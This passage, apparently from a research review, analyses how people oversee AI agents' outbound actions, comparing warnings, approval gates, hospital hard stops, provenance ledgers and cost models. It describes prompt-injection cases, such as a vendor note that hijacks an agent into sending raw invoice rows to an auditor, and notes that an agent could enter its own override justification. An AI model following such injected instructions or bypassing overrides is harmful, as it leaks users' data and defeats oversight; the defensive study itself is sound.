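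The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant saw one of three warnings:

| Warning | What the participant saw | Noticed something | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | One general notice at the start | 8.6% | 47 of 549 tasks |
| Reminder | An icon and a short warning beside every response | 20.0% | 36 of 180 tasks |
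| Alert | A dialog after suspicious output, which halted the participant's work until they acknowledged it | 25.0% | 45 of 180 tasks |

The counts assume that the percentages are shares of tasks, not of people. This is probably right, because Li and colleagues classify 28 per cent of participants (85 of 303) as having noticed an attack, which is higher than any of the three rates.

The gap between the notice and the reminder is too large to attribute to chance, but the gap of nine tasks in 180 between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. The experiment therefore supports keeping a warning in view, but gives little reason to think that interrupting people adds much.

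Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interruption is essential. They compare the alert with the notice, which is a weak comparison because only 24 per cent of the people who received the notice were aware of it. The share of people who could describe the attack correctly is somewhat better evidence for the alert. It apparently rose from 2.7 per cent with the notice to 17.2 per cent with the alert, although the paper labels these figures inconsistently.

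All three warnings were advisory rather than approval gates, because the agent could act without the participant's answer. The alert was the hardest to overlook. It stopped the participant's work after the agent had produced suspicious output, but Li and colleagues don't describe it as holding the agent's action. In the email task, the agent replied to the attacker on its own, so leaving the alert unanswered would have halted the participant's work without preventing the data from leaving.

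### Why the alert helped so little with email

The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others. In the cover letter task, the share of people who noticed something was 6.3 per cent with the notice and 40 per cent with the alert. In the web search task, the shares were 9.8 and 50 per cent. In the email task, the one closest to a data leak, they were 9.3 and 15 per cent.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A person can reread a letter in a minute, but has to work harder to check an email exchange or a travel plan. The travel task fits this explanation, because the attack added $10 to one company's fare and participants could find the error only by looking up the real price. The noticing rate in that task rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent.

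The result of the email task may have a simpler explanation. The attack on the cover letter left a visible clue by making the agent spell "University" as "Universität". The attack on the mailbox deleted the evidence, so a participant who stopped and looked again may have found nothing to see. If so, the remedy is to show the email before the agent sends it, while the recipient and the text are still there to read.

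The email figures are also very uncertain. If the 60 people who saw the alert were spread evenly over the tasks, about 20 did the email task, and 3 of those noticed something. The true rate could then be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent, so the alert may have had no effect on the email task or a large one.

### Warnings that make people more trusting

Participants who missed the attacks often said at the end that they trusted AI more than before, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert rather than only the notice. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues think people took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

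People may naturally infer that an email without a warning is safe to send, which can be dangerous. Suppose an account manager sees a warning whenever an outgoing file contains card numbers. He may assume that the software would also warn him about order values, and so read an email without a warning less carefully than if the software had never warned him about anything. Whether he is right depends on the administrator's rules, which he has probably never seen.

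Among participants who saw the alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96). The higher rating came from the people the alert had failed to help, which weakens Li and colleagues' reading of the high ratings as evidence that people value such interruptions. When asked what protection they wanted, 61 per cent of participants chose real-time warnings and 52 per cent chose confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending emails, but these preferences are a poor guide to what would protect them.

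The finding about trust has weaknesses too. People who discover that an agent has deceived them will tend to trust it less, so those who missed the attack would look trusting by comparison, whichever warning they saw. The researchers also asked about trust in a questionnaire but didn't measure whether trusting participants then checked less.

### Limits of the experiment

The study had no group that worked without a warning, but this matters less than it might because three-quarters of the people who got the notice didn't register it. A more serious problem is that noticing is not the same as refusing, so a participant who answered "unsure" may have accepted the agent's work anyway.

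The experiment also had no harmless tasks, so somebody who called every output questionable would have got a perfect score. A constant reminder about risk gives people a reason to answer "unsure" without having seen anything wrong. The rise in correct descriptions suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

The questionnaire may have revealed the study's purpose. In the sample questionnaire for the cover letter task, participants are told that one letter contained manipulated content and asked how severe they think the problem is. If they answered this right after the task, they began the next one knowing that the agent could be under attack. The low rates would then be more worrying, because even people who had been told about one attack missed most of the others.

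The group sizes are also inconsistent. The text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60. The results are probably based on the uneven groups, because those sizes reproduce the overall rate of 14.1 per cent that Li and colleagues report, while even groups would give about 18 per cent. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one group, so the people who saw the notice may have joined the study at a different time or in a different way. Differences between the people could then explain part of the gap between the notice and the other two warnings.

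### Hard and soft stops in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug or a test, the hospital's ordering system checks the order and may show an alert. Clinicians get approval fatigue much as agents' users do. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* cites a finding that clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95 per cent of alerts. Hospitals have therefore tried alerts that are harder to dismiss, and medical researchers sort alerts by what the clinician must do to go ahead.

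| Medical term | What the clinician must do to go ahead | Equivalent for an outbound action |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Nothing | Advisory warning |
| Soft stop | Acknowledge the alert and enter a reason | Block with override |
| Nearly hard stop | Certify the need for the order in a deliberately inconvenient way | Block with override |
| Hard stop | Get a third party to lift the block, if anyone can | Approval by a second person, or hard deny |

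The definition of a hard stop comes from a 2018 systematic review by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. Other sources use the terms more loosely. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement, and the University of Pennsylvania's health system uses the term for an alert that doesn't block the order. A study that compares hard stops with soft stops may therefore be comparing two ways of stopping people, so it needs a close reading before it is used as evidence about warnings.

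### The trial that ended early

From August 2006 to February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop. It concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications, though some patients need both.

Strom's team randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. In one group, a clinician who ordered the second drug saw a pop-up saying that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get round this either by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who had ordered both drugs, as was usual at these hospitals.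 The trial therefore compared stopping people with having a colleague inform them by phone, rather than with showing them an on-screen warning.

The team counted a response as a success if the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports success in 57.2 per cent of cases with the block and 13.5 per cent with the usual phone call. The block was clearly more effective by this measure, but the ten-minute limit biases the comparison in its favour. If a pharmacist phoned after fifteen minutes and persuaded the clinician to cancel the drug, that would not count as a success.

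The hospital's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would obviously work and that withholding it from half the clinicians would be wrong. It agreed on condition that someone monitored the patients. Six months later the board ended the trial because four patients in the group with the block had not received a drug when they needed it. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but Strom told HealthExec that the block "later caused harm".

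This problem didn't show up in the measure of success, because a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed counted as a success, just like one who avoided a dangerous combination.

In the trial, the block was triggered in 194 cases, and clinicians dropped the order in 111 of them. If they had behaved like the other group, they would have dropped about 26. By this rough estimate, the block stopped about 85 extra orders. It also led to four known delays, about one for every 21 extra orders stopped. This can't show whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody knows how many of the 85 patients would have bled.

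Even an alert on a well-chosen target can have such effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. But it also cites a study in which infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

### Direct comparisons of the two kinds of stop

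Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, most of which reported improvements. Only four compared hard stops with soft stops directly, and hard stops did better in three. The fourth was about orders to keep a patient in restraints, which doctors have to renew. Both kinds of alert improved renewals compared with no alert, with no difference between them, so a reminder is apparently enough when the doctor already means to act.

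The clearest difference comes from a study of duplicate laboratory tests at the Cleveland Clinic. *Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) compared a hard stop, which made doctors phone the laboratory and justify the test, with an alert they could bypass on screen without giving a reason. The hard stop was effective in 92.3 per cent of cases and the alert in 42.6 per cent. If all the remaining orders went through, duplicates were about seven times as likely to get past the alert as to get past the hard stop.

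Some of that gap may come from differences between the hospitals rather than between the hard stop and the alert. Phyllis Maguire explains in the magazine *Today's Hospitalist* that the clinic used the hard stop at its main campus and the alert in its regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice. Doctors at the two kinds of site may have differed in how readily they gave up a test.

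Procop (2014) reported that a hard stop at the Cleveland Clinic blocked 11,790 duplicate orders in two years, and a search for harm to patients found none. The result differed from Philadelphia's because blocking a duplicate blood test does little harm when the first result is already on file, whereas a patient who needs an antibiotic today can't wait. A block can be harmless or dangerous depending on how often the blocked action was necessary.

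Other hospital results are harder to interpret. ACP's *Computerized clinical decision support may help reduce unnecessary C. diff testing* (2022) describes 15 US hospitals that introduced hard or soft stops on tests for a gut infection. Testing fell afterwards, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the stops or anything else the hospitals changed in those two years caused the fall.

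Medical studies provide reasonable evidence that hard stops prevent more orders than soft stops, but almost none on which is better for patients. No study in the review compared how often each type harmed patients.

### How people get round a stop

Advocates of warnings claim that people who are blocked look for another route. There is little evidence for this from office software, but there is some from the hospital studies. TechTarget reports that ten studies in the review covered users' experience, and three of them found that clinicians accepted hard stops poorly and worked around them.

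One hospital added a hard stop to one of its note templates, requiring doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy. Doctors avoided the template and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. In a third study, doctors had to complete a pain assessment, and many clicked through it by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records.

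All three have office equivalents. An employee can send the spreadsheet from a program that the DLP software doesn't inspect, remove the confidential label, or pick the first business justification on the list. The last two also spoil the records the organisation would use to improve its rules. But seven of the ten studies did not report this kind of resistance. Researchers attributed high acceptance to consulting users, revising the alerts quickly and, in one case, rarely showing hard stops.

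### From doctors' orders to agents' actions

The hospital results transfer poorly to the approval prompts that most agents use today. The stops that worked best made a doctor phone somebody, whereas an agent's approval prompt usually takes one click. Of the hospital measures, it most resembles the Cleveland alert that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. Even that alert stopped 43 per cent of duplicates, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 14 per cent of dangerous commands. To get results like those of a hard stop, an organisation would have to make approval take more effort, for instance by asking for a second person's agreement.

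The stops in the Philadelphia trial were also rare. The block produced 194 cases among nearly 1,000 clinicians in six months, or about one for every five clinicians, so few of them can have grown tired of it. An account manager who answers 40 requests a day is in a very different position. Nothing in the trial suggests that making each request more inconvenient would help, and doing so would probably push him to switch the prompts off. The trial's result is relevant to a gate that holds a handful of outbound actions a month, such as emails with the full customer list to a new recipient.

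One mechanism should carry over well, which is that a stop doesn't depend on attention. A doctor's order fails unless the doctor does something more, and a gated email stays inside the organisation even if the account manager is busy, distracted or asleep. Li and colleagues found that people absorbed in a task overlook warnings, and their participants had delegated work to an agent, as an account manager does. This is a reason to rely more on defaults and less on what people notice. However, inattention also delays legitimate emails, as it delayed four patients' drugs.

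Somebody approving an agent's email has more to do at the same stop than the doctors did, though. A doctor has written the order himself, and the pop-up adds one fact he may not know, that the patient is already taking the other drug. The person approving the email hasn't written it and may not have opened the attachment, so he has to find out what the email contains before he can judge it.

Inconvenience is also a weaker deterrent when an agent can deal with it. A ten-minute phone call deters a busy doctor, but an agent can type a justification with almost no effort. If an agent works in a browser where the account manager is logged in, it could choose a business reason from Microsoft's list and send the email, and the log would show an override by the account manager. An organisation that uses blocks with override for agents therefore has to put the override where the agent can't reach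 it, such as on the user's phone.

Informing people worked with the hospital employees who had snooped in patient records, but those employees already knew what they had done. An account manager whose agent has attached the wrong file doesn't know anything is wrong, so a warning has to name the file and the recipient to be useful.

An organisation could compare the two approaches on its own staff by taking one DLP rule, such as the rule for customer data going to outsiders, and randomly assigning teams to a warning or to a block with override. It would need to count the legitimate emails that were delayed or never sent, as well as the harmful ones that got through. Strom's team learned of the four delayed treatments in a trial that the ethics board had allowed only with monitoring. The trial's main measure would have counted those delays as successes.

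## How much does the content of the prompt matter?

An approval gate forces the account manager to answer, but he can answer well only if the prompt gives him the information he needs. Most approval prompts show only the pending action. That is enough for him to spot a problem when the action itself looks wrong, such as an email to a stranger, but not when the harm comes from something the agent did several steps earlier.

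### A harmless-looking request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The run then goes wrong in three steps:

1. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions.
2. Following those instructions, it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
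3. It asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

Even a prompt that includes the full call shows only that the user has allowed the agent to send files, that the auditor is the right recipient, and that report.csv is a natural name for a file of totals. To recognise the violation, the user must connect the attachment with the rows it came from and with the restriction they set at the start.

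He could open the file, and in this case he would probably notice the raw rows. But opening the file takes time and doesn't always work, because a column of figures doesn't show which of two source files the agent took it from.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation "local" if the pending call is enough to reveal it, and "cumulative" if somebody has to relate the call to earlier events to see it. The same mistake can be either: the violation is local if the account manager's agent attaches a file named all_customers.xlsx to the supplier's email, but cumulative if the agent first copies the order values into deliveries.xlsx and attaches that.

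### Tracking where a file came from

Their remedy is software that records each file's origins. A recorder outside the agent logs every call the agent makes, with its arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's own description of what it did. When the agent writes a new file, the software assigns it the origins of everything the agent used to make it:

`origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)`

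The new file's list of origins includes all the origins of its inputs. The list may include sources from which the agent copied nothing, but it doesn't omit any sensitive source. Before the agent sends the file, the software compares the file's history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

A list of the file's origins isn't enough to settle the invoice case, because a genuine summary is also made by adding up the raw rows. The software therefore also has to check how the agent derived the file. If the agent runs a script that reads the rows and writes the file, a recorder that captures only the script's input and output may be unable to distinguish totals from copied rows.

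Hossain and colleagues tested the software on 120 harmful requests made from 24 templates. It recognised 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and wrongly allowed 7. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate requests. Of the 80 cumulative violations, it caught 69 with its full record, 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without any memory of earlier events. A person who sees only the next step is in much the same position as the software without that memory.

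The software depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the software caught 51 of the 80. An organisation would probably have similar gaps in its record if its agents used tools from several suppliers and some of those tools didn't report what they do.

### Four versions of the prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested whether such a record helps people by asking 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group used a different prompt. The fullest prompt is called the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

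| Prompt | What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | The description and the call's full arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | All of that, the user's original restriction, and every earlier event in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
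| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The ledger shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient, and highlights relevant earlier events. It states the combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, this statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The ledger doesn't indicate whether this breaks the restriction.

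Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved. It also doubled the time per decision, and reviewers found it more demanding. An account manager with 40 requests a day would spend about 22 minutes on them instead of 11. The extra time is worthwhile if it prevents a leak of customer data, but it gives him another reason to switch the prompts off.

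### More facts or better organisation

Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The share of harmful requests that reviewers approved fell by 30.8 percentage points from the plain prompt to the ledger, and 22.5 points of that fall came between the plain prompt and the log. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the ledger.

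That difference of ten decisions could easily be chance. After adjusting for task type, task length and request order, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. They give no interval for the larger fall between the plain prompt and the log, but that fall would still be clearly different from zero if its margin were also about 12 points either way.

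The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, though these should have suited it best. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each design. One sentence may be too short to explain a file whose contents passed through three other files.

The log also added both the user's restriction and the history of events, so the study can't show which of them helped. This matters in practice because any product can quote the user's own instruction in the prompt, but a trustworthy history requires a recorder that covers every tool.

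### What the study leaves open

The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media. Each group had 20 people, so a few careless participants could noticeably shift its result. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers assigned people to groups. They didn't register their analyses in advance, and they call them exploratory.

A bigger difference from ordinary work is that half the study's requests were harmful, which keeps reviewers alert. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and people still refused at the study's rates, the ledger would raise the chance of catching the harmful request from 45 to 76 per cent, but it would also raise the number of legitimate requests refused from about 83 to 142. That is roughly 190 more legitimate requests refused for each extra harmful one caught. In practice approval fatigue would make reviewers refuse fewer requests of both kinds, and nobody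 has tested whether a fuller prompt slows that fatigue.

The ledger's statements were also always correct in the study. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias, and they recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately inserted errors.

Software that can recognise a violation well enough to describe it may also be able to block it without asking a person. Hossain and colleagues also used their software as an automatic block, with two small open models as the agents. The agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks without the block, and in 6 and 7 with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs when the block was on. The researchers suggest letting the software block the clear cases and sending the "unknown" ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. This would also keep the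 number of prompts down, but people would have to judge the requests about which the least is known.

The same prompt can also get very different answers. In Yan's simulated day, the people who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Another 35 people, who saw the same descriptions, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and sending information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the prompts then appeared, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions. They approved 15 of 31 requests to post publicly that the user was travelling, compared with 7 of 34 in the group that decided on every action.

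Part of this gap arises because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and so didn't see the prompt. But even counting the actions that rules settled automatically, the agent carried out 60 per cent of the unrequested actions in this group, although the prompts clearly described the data and the recipient. Yan added some of the group's members later without random assignment, so the people may have differed too. People who have just set rules may also feel they have already been careful.

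### Displays that make people surer

A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent using its existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots, and missed small errors that changed the result. When the agent calculated the savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two. A prompt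 that relies on the agent's account of its work would repeat such mistakes, which is a good reason to take the facts from a separate recorder.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent when shown a text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested each kind of summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The process in the invoice example also looks reasonable, since the agent reads invoices, writes a report and sends it to the auditor.

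For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
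| Average confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster but hardly more accurate. The paper's averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements with the new display were both on answers that were right. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, but this result is based on only 11 judgements per display, and the interval for the effect only just excludes zero.

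Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks beside completed requirements. The researchers added these by hand, giving a requirement a check mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. This may be because the ledger takes its facts from a recorder and leaves the verdict to the reviewer, but the two studies differ in many other ways. The account manager is probably safer reading "built from the full customer spreadsheet" than seeing a check mark beside "addresses only".

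Participants in the third study judged finished answers to research questions, and many searched the web to redo the task themselves. Someone approving an email usually has no independent answer to compare it with, so they may do worse.

### Checking during the task

The later a prompt appears, the more history it has to include, so one way to simplify it is to ask earlier. People also want an agent to ask before it commits them to something. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students rated how much they wanted to approve an agent's work on several tasks. Ratings averaged 4.65 for an email task and between 2.50 and 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. The students also trusted the agent least on the email task, where it had not asked for their confirmation.

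*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision of when to check an agent's work as a calculation. If an agent completes each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, it completes ten in a row correctly only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a step goes wrong, a user who checks only at the end must find the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Checking every step avoids this but takes up all the user's time.

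The model estimates the expected time for each possible next check as the time to look at the result, plus the chance of an error multiplied by the time to find the first wrong step, correct it and redo the later ones. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70 per cent chance of getting each of the first two steps right, 90 per cent for the third and 85 per cent for each of the last two. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the schedule has checks after steps two and three, and the last two steps run without a check between them.

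Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early and 2 per cent when the mistake came midway. For late mistakes, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent longer. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checks during the task.

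Each check also took 38 per cent less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. This finding is the most relevant to cumulative violations. If the user in the invoice example had looked at report.csv just after the agent created it, he would have had one step to understand instead of a whole run. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) similarly reports that several participants found step-by-step control more valuable as the parts of a task came to depend on one another.

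But the study measured time and errors, not leaks, and three features of the model make it unsafe as a schedule for outbound actions:

- It checks a step after the agent has taken it. For an email, that is too late, however soon the check follows.
- It assumes the agent can redo a wrong step at a known cost in seconds, and nobody can redo a disclosure.
- It asks less often as the agent improves. In a simulated task with 16 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, it scheduled a single check at the end. If the agent had sent an email at step nine, the user would have learned of it seven steps later.

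Zhou and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They propose adding financial cost, risk and other downsides to the model, and studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is estimated to be. An organisation could put an approval gate on every risky send and use the model's schedule for the work that leads up to it.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

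The earliest time to ask for approval is before the agent has done anything, when the user can approve a plan instead of individual steps. Wang and colleagues describe a research system called ACE that replaces the separate prompts with one decision about an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and, later, its finished code. The user can accept or refuse Devin's plan, or attach comments or changes to it.

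A plan gives the user an overview that a single step doesn't, so it is useful when the agent has misunderstood the task. If an account manager reads "email the customer spreadsheet to the supplier" in a plan, he can correct it before the agent opens the file. This works only if the plan names the attachment.

Approving a plan in advance does much less against an attack during the run. In the invoice example, the user would be right to approve a plan to reconcile the invoices, write a summary and send it to the auditor. The agent departs from that plan only when it reads the vendor's note. A person or program still has to compare the finished file with the plan, which brings back the problem of knowing where the file came from.

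People also find it hard to tell good plans from bad ones. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. The study counted trust as well placed if participants trusted a correct plan or result, or distrusted a faulty one.

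Neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate. He and colleagues think this may be because the agent's plans looked plausible even when wrong. Involvement did help people repair faulty plans and actions, but it was mentally demanding and made some plans worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, so current agents would make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why their remaining faulty plans should look less plausible.

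Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but the two rates would differ even if users examined both equally closely.

A user can reject a plan because of any one of the many choices in it. Suppose a plan contains 16 choices and the user has an independent 3 per cent chance of objecting to each. He would then reject 39 per cent of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even though he scrutinises each choice only as closely as he does a single request.

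Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a single request. A user who rejects a plan may want another approach, which is easy to ask for because the agent hasn't started. Single requests are mostly routine, and refusing one interrupts the work. The plans and requests may also come from different users and different kinds of task.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users approved. It could measure this as it measured approvals of single commands, by inserting the same harmful step into a plan for some testers and into a permission prompt for others. If the testers reviewing plans caught the step more often, that would be evidence that people review plans better than single commands.

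## Choosing which actions to gate, warn about or block

A more detailed approval prompt helps people refuse harmful requests but takes twice as long to read, so an organisation can't show one before every send. It has to decide which outbound actions need approval, which need only a warning, and which to block. Estimating the cost of each option helps even when most of the inputs are guesses, because it shows which guesses affect the decision.

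### The cost of each option

The same formula gives the expected cost of any option for a single outbound action:

`expected cost = p(1 − c)L + T + (1 − p)rB`

- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- c is the catch rate, here the share of harmful actions that the option stops before the data leaves.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- T is the cost of review and delay.
- r is the share of legitimate actions that the option stops.
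- B is the cost of stopping a legitimate action.

Logging stops nothing and takes up nobody's time, so it costs pL. A hard deny stops everything, which makes c and r both 1, so it costs (1 − p)B. Gates and warnings fall in between. A gate is better than a warning when the extra harm it prevents is worth more than the extra review and the extra legitimate work it stops:

`p(c_gate − c_warning)L > (T_gate − T_warning) + (1 − p)(r_gate − r_warning)B`

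If nobody reads the warning in time, it has the same effect as logging, and the condition simplifies to `pcL > T + (1 − p)rB`.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses a simpler version for an agent that decides for itself when to ask a person. In this version, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If asking costs 50 cents and an error costs $2,000, it should ask unless it is at least 99.975 per cent sure it is right. This assumes that the person always gives the right answer. A person who catches only 45 per cent of errors prevents less harm per question, so the agent should ask somewhat less often.

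*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that unreviewed errors can lead to further errors. In its model, if an unreviewed action causes expected harm worth 80 per cent of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is still to review about 92 per cent of actions. If errors did not lead to further errors, the cheapest policy would be to review none. The model is conceptual, uses no measured inputs and also leaves out the catch rate.

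### A worked example

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails a month, 2 of them harmful. A leak costs $2,000, stopping a legitimate email costs $100, and an approver's time costs $60 an hour. These figures are invented, but the catch rates and reading times come from Hossain and colleagues. The plain prompt had a catch rate of 45 per cent and a reading time of 16.3 seconds, while the fullest prompt had a catch rate of 75.8 per cent and a reading time of 33.2 seconds.

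Suppose also that a detector flags 90 per cent of harmful emails and 2 per cent of legitimate ones. It would flag about 22 emails a month, 20 of them legitimate.

| Option | Harmful emails that get out | Legitimate emails stopped | Review time | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log everything | 2 | 0 | None | $4,000 |
| Warn about flagged emails, but nobody reacts in time | 2 | 0 | None | $4,000 |
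| Gate everything, plain prompt | 1.1 | 83 | 4.5 hours | $10,800 |
| Gate flagged emails, fuller prompt | 0.64 | 3 | 12 minutes | $1,560 |
| Block flagged emails | 0.2 | 20 | None | $2,400 |

Gating everything costs more than doing nothing, because the approvers refuse 83 legitimate emails. People in an ordinary office would probably refuse fewer, but gating everything would be better than logging only if they refused less than about 1.5 per cent of legitimate emails.

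The fuller prompt reduces the number of harmful emails that get out, and the detector saves enough review time to make that prompt practical. With the detector and the plain prompt, 1.19 harmful emails would get out, slightly more than if approvers reviewed every email with the plain prompt, but review would take 6 minutes instead of 4.5 hours. Using the fuller prompt on all 1,000 emails would let out 0.48, if approvers stayed equally careful through more than nine hours of reading.

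The figure of 0.64 assumes that approvers are as good at judging flagged emails as any others. It could be as low as 0.48 if they tend to miss the same emails as the detector, or as high as 0.68 if they tend to miss different ones.

The assumptions about the detector are a little optimistic. The software that Hossain and colleagues tested recognised 89 per cent of violations but raised false alarms on 4 per cent of legitimate requests. That false-alarm rate would double the number of prompts. RTBAS, a research system described by Wang and colleagues, requests approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments it prevented all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2 per cent. Neither result shows how well a detector would work on an organisation's own email.

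### When the ranking changes

The gate on flagged emails is the cheapest option only for medium-sized losses. With the other figures unchanged, it costs more than it saves if a leak costs less than about $220. If a leak costs more than about $3,900, blocking every flagged email is cheaper. An approver who misses a quarter of harmful sends is a poor safeguard against the most damaging ones, because each miss is very expensive.

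The harm from stopping legitimate work can rise with the harm from a leak. An email containing a confidential bid would do great damage if it reached the wrong person, and also if it missed the deadline. In the example, blocking does less harm overall than gating once a leak is about 39 times as harmful as stopping a legitimate email. An organisation can easily underestimate the harm from stopping legitimate work, as the hospital did when a block on a dangerous drug combination delayed four patients' treatment.

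Gating flagged emails costs less than blocking them only if approvers catch more than about 53 per cent of the harmful ones they see. If they caught 14 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the gate would cost about $3,800 a month, only slightly less than logging.

The case for blocking is also stronger if the detector flags fewer legitimate emails. If it flagged less than about 1 per cent of them, the organisation would save money by blocking every flagged email. If it flagged more than about 19 per cent, even the gate would cost more than logging, because approvers would refuse too many legitimate emails.

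A warning would work better than the gate only if it led the account manager to stop more than about two-thirds of the flagged harmful emails in time. That is conceivable when he is at his desk and can still cancel the send. But in the experiment on hijacked agents, only 15 per cent of people noticed anything wrong in the email task, even with the strongest warning.

These thresholds account for the time people spend reading, but not for the delay to held emails. If delay cost $10 per held email, the gate on flagged emails would cost about $220 more a month, and the gate on all emails would cost $10,000 more.

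### More prompts, fewer catches

The example treats the catch rate as fixed, but people catch less as prompts multiply. A new gate therefore has a hidden cost, because it makes approvers less careful with the requests they already receive. Suppose H harmful actions already go through gates, and one more prompt lowers the catch rate by d. The new gate is worthwhile only if

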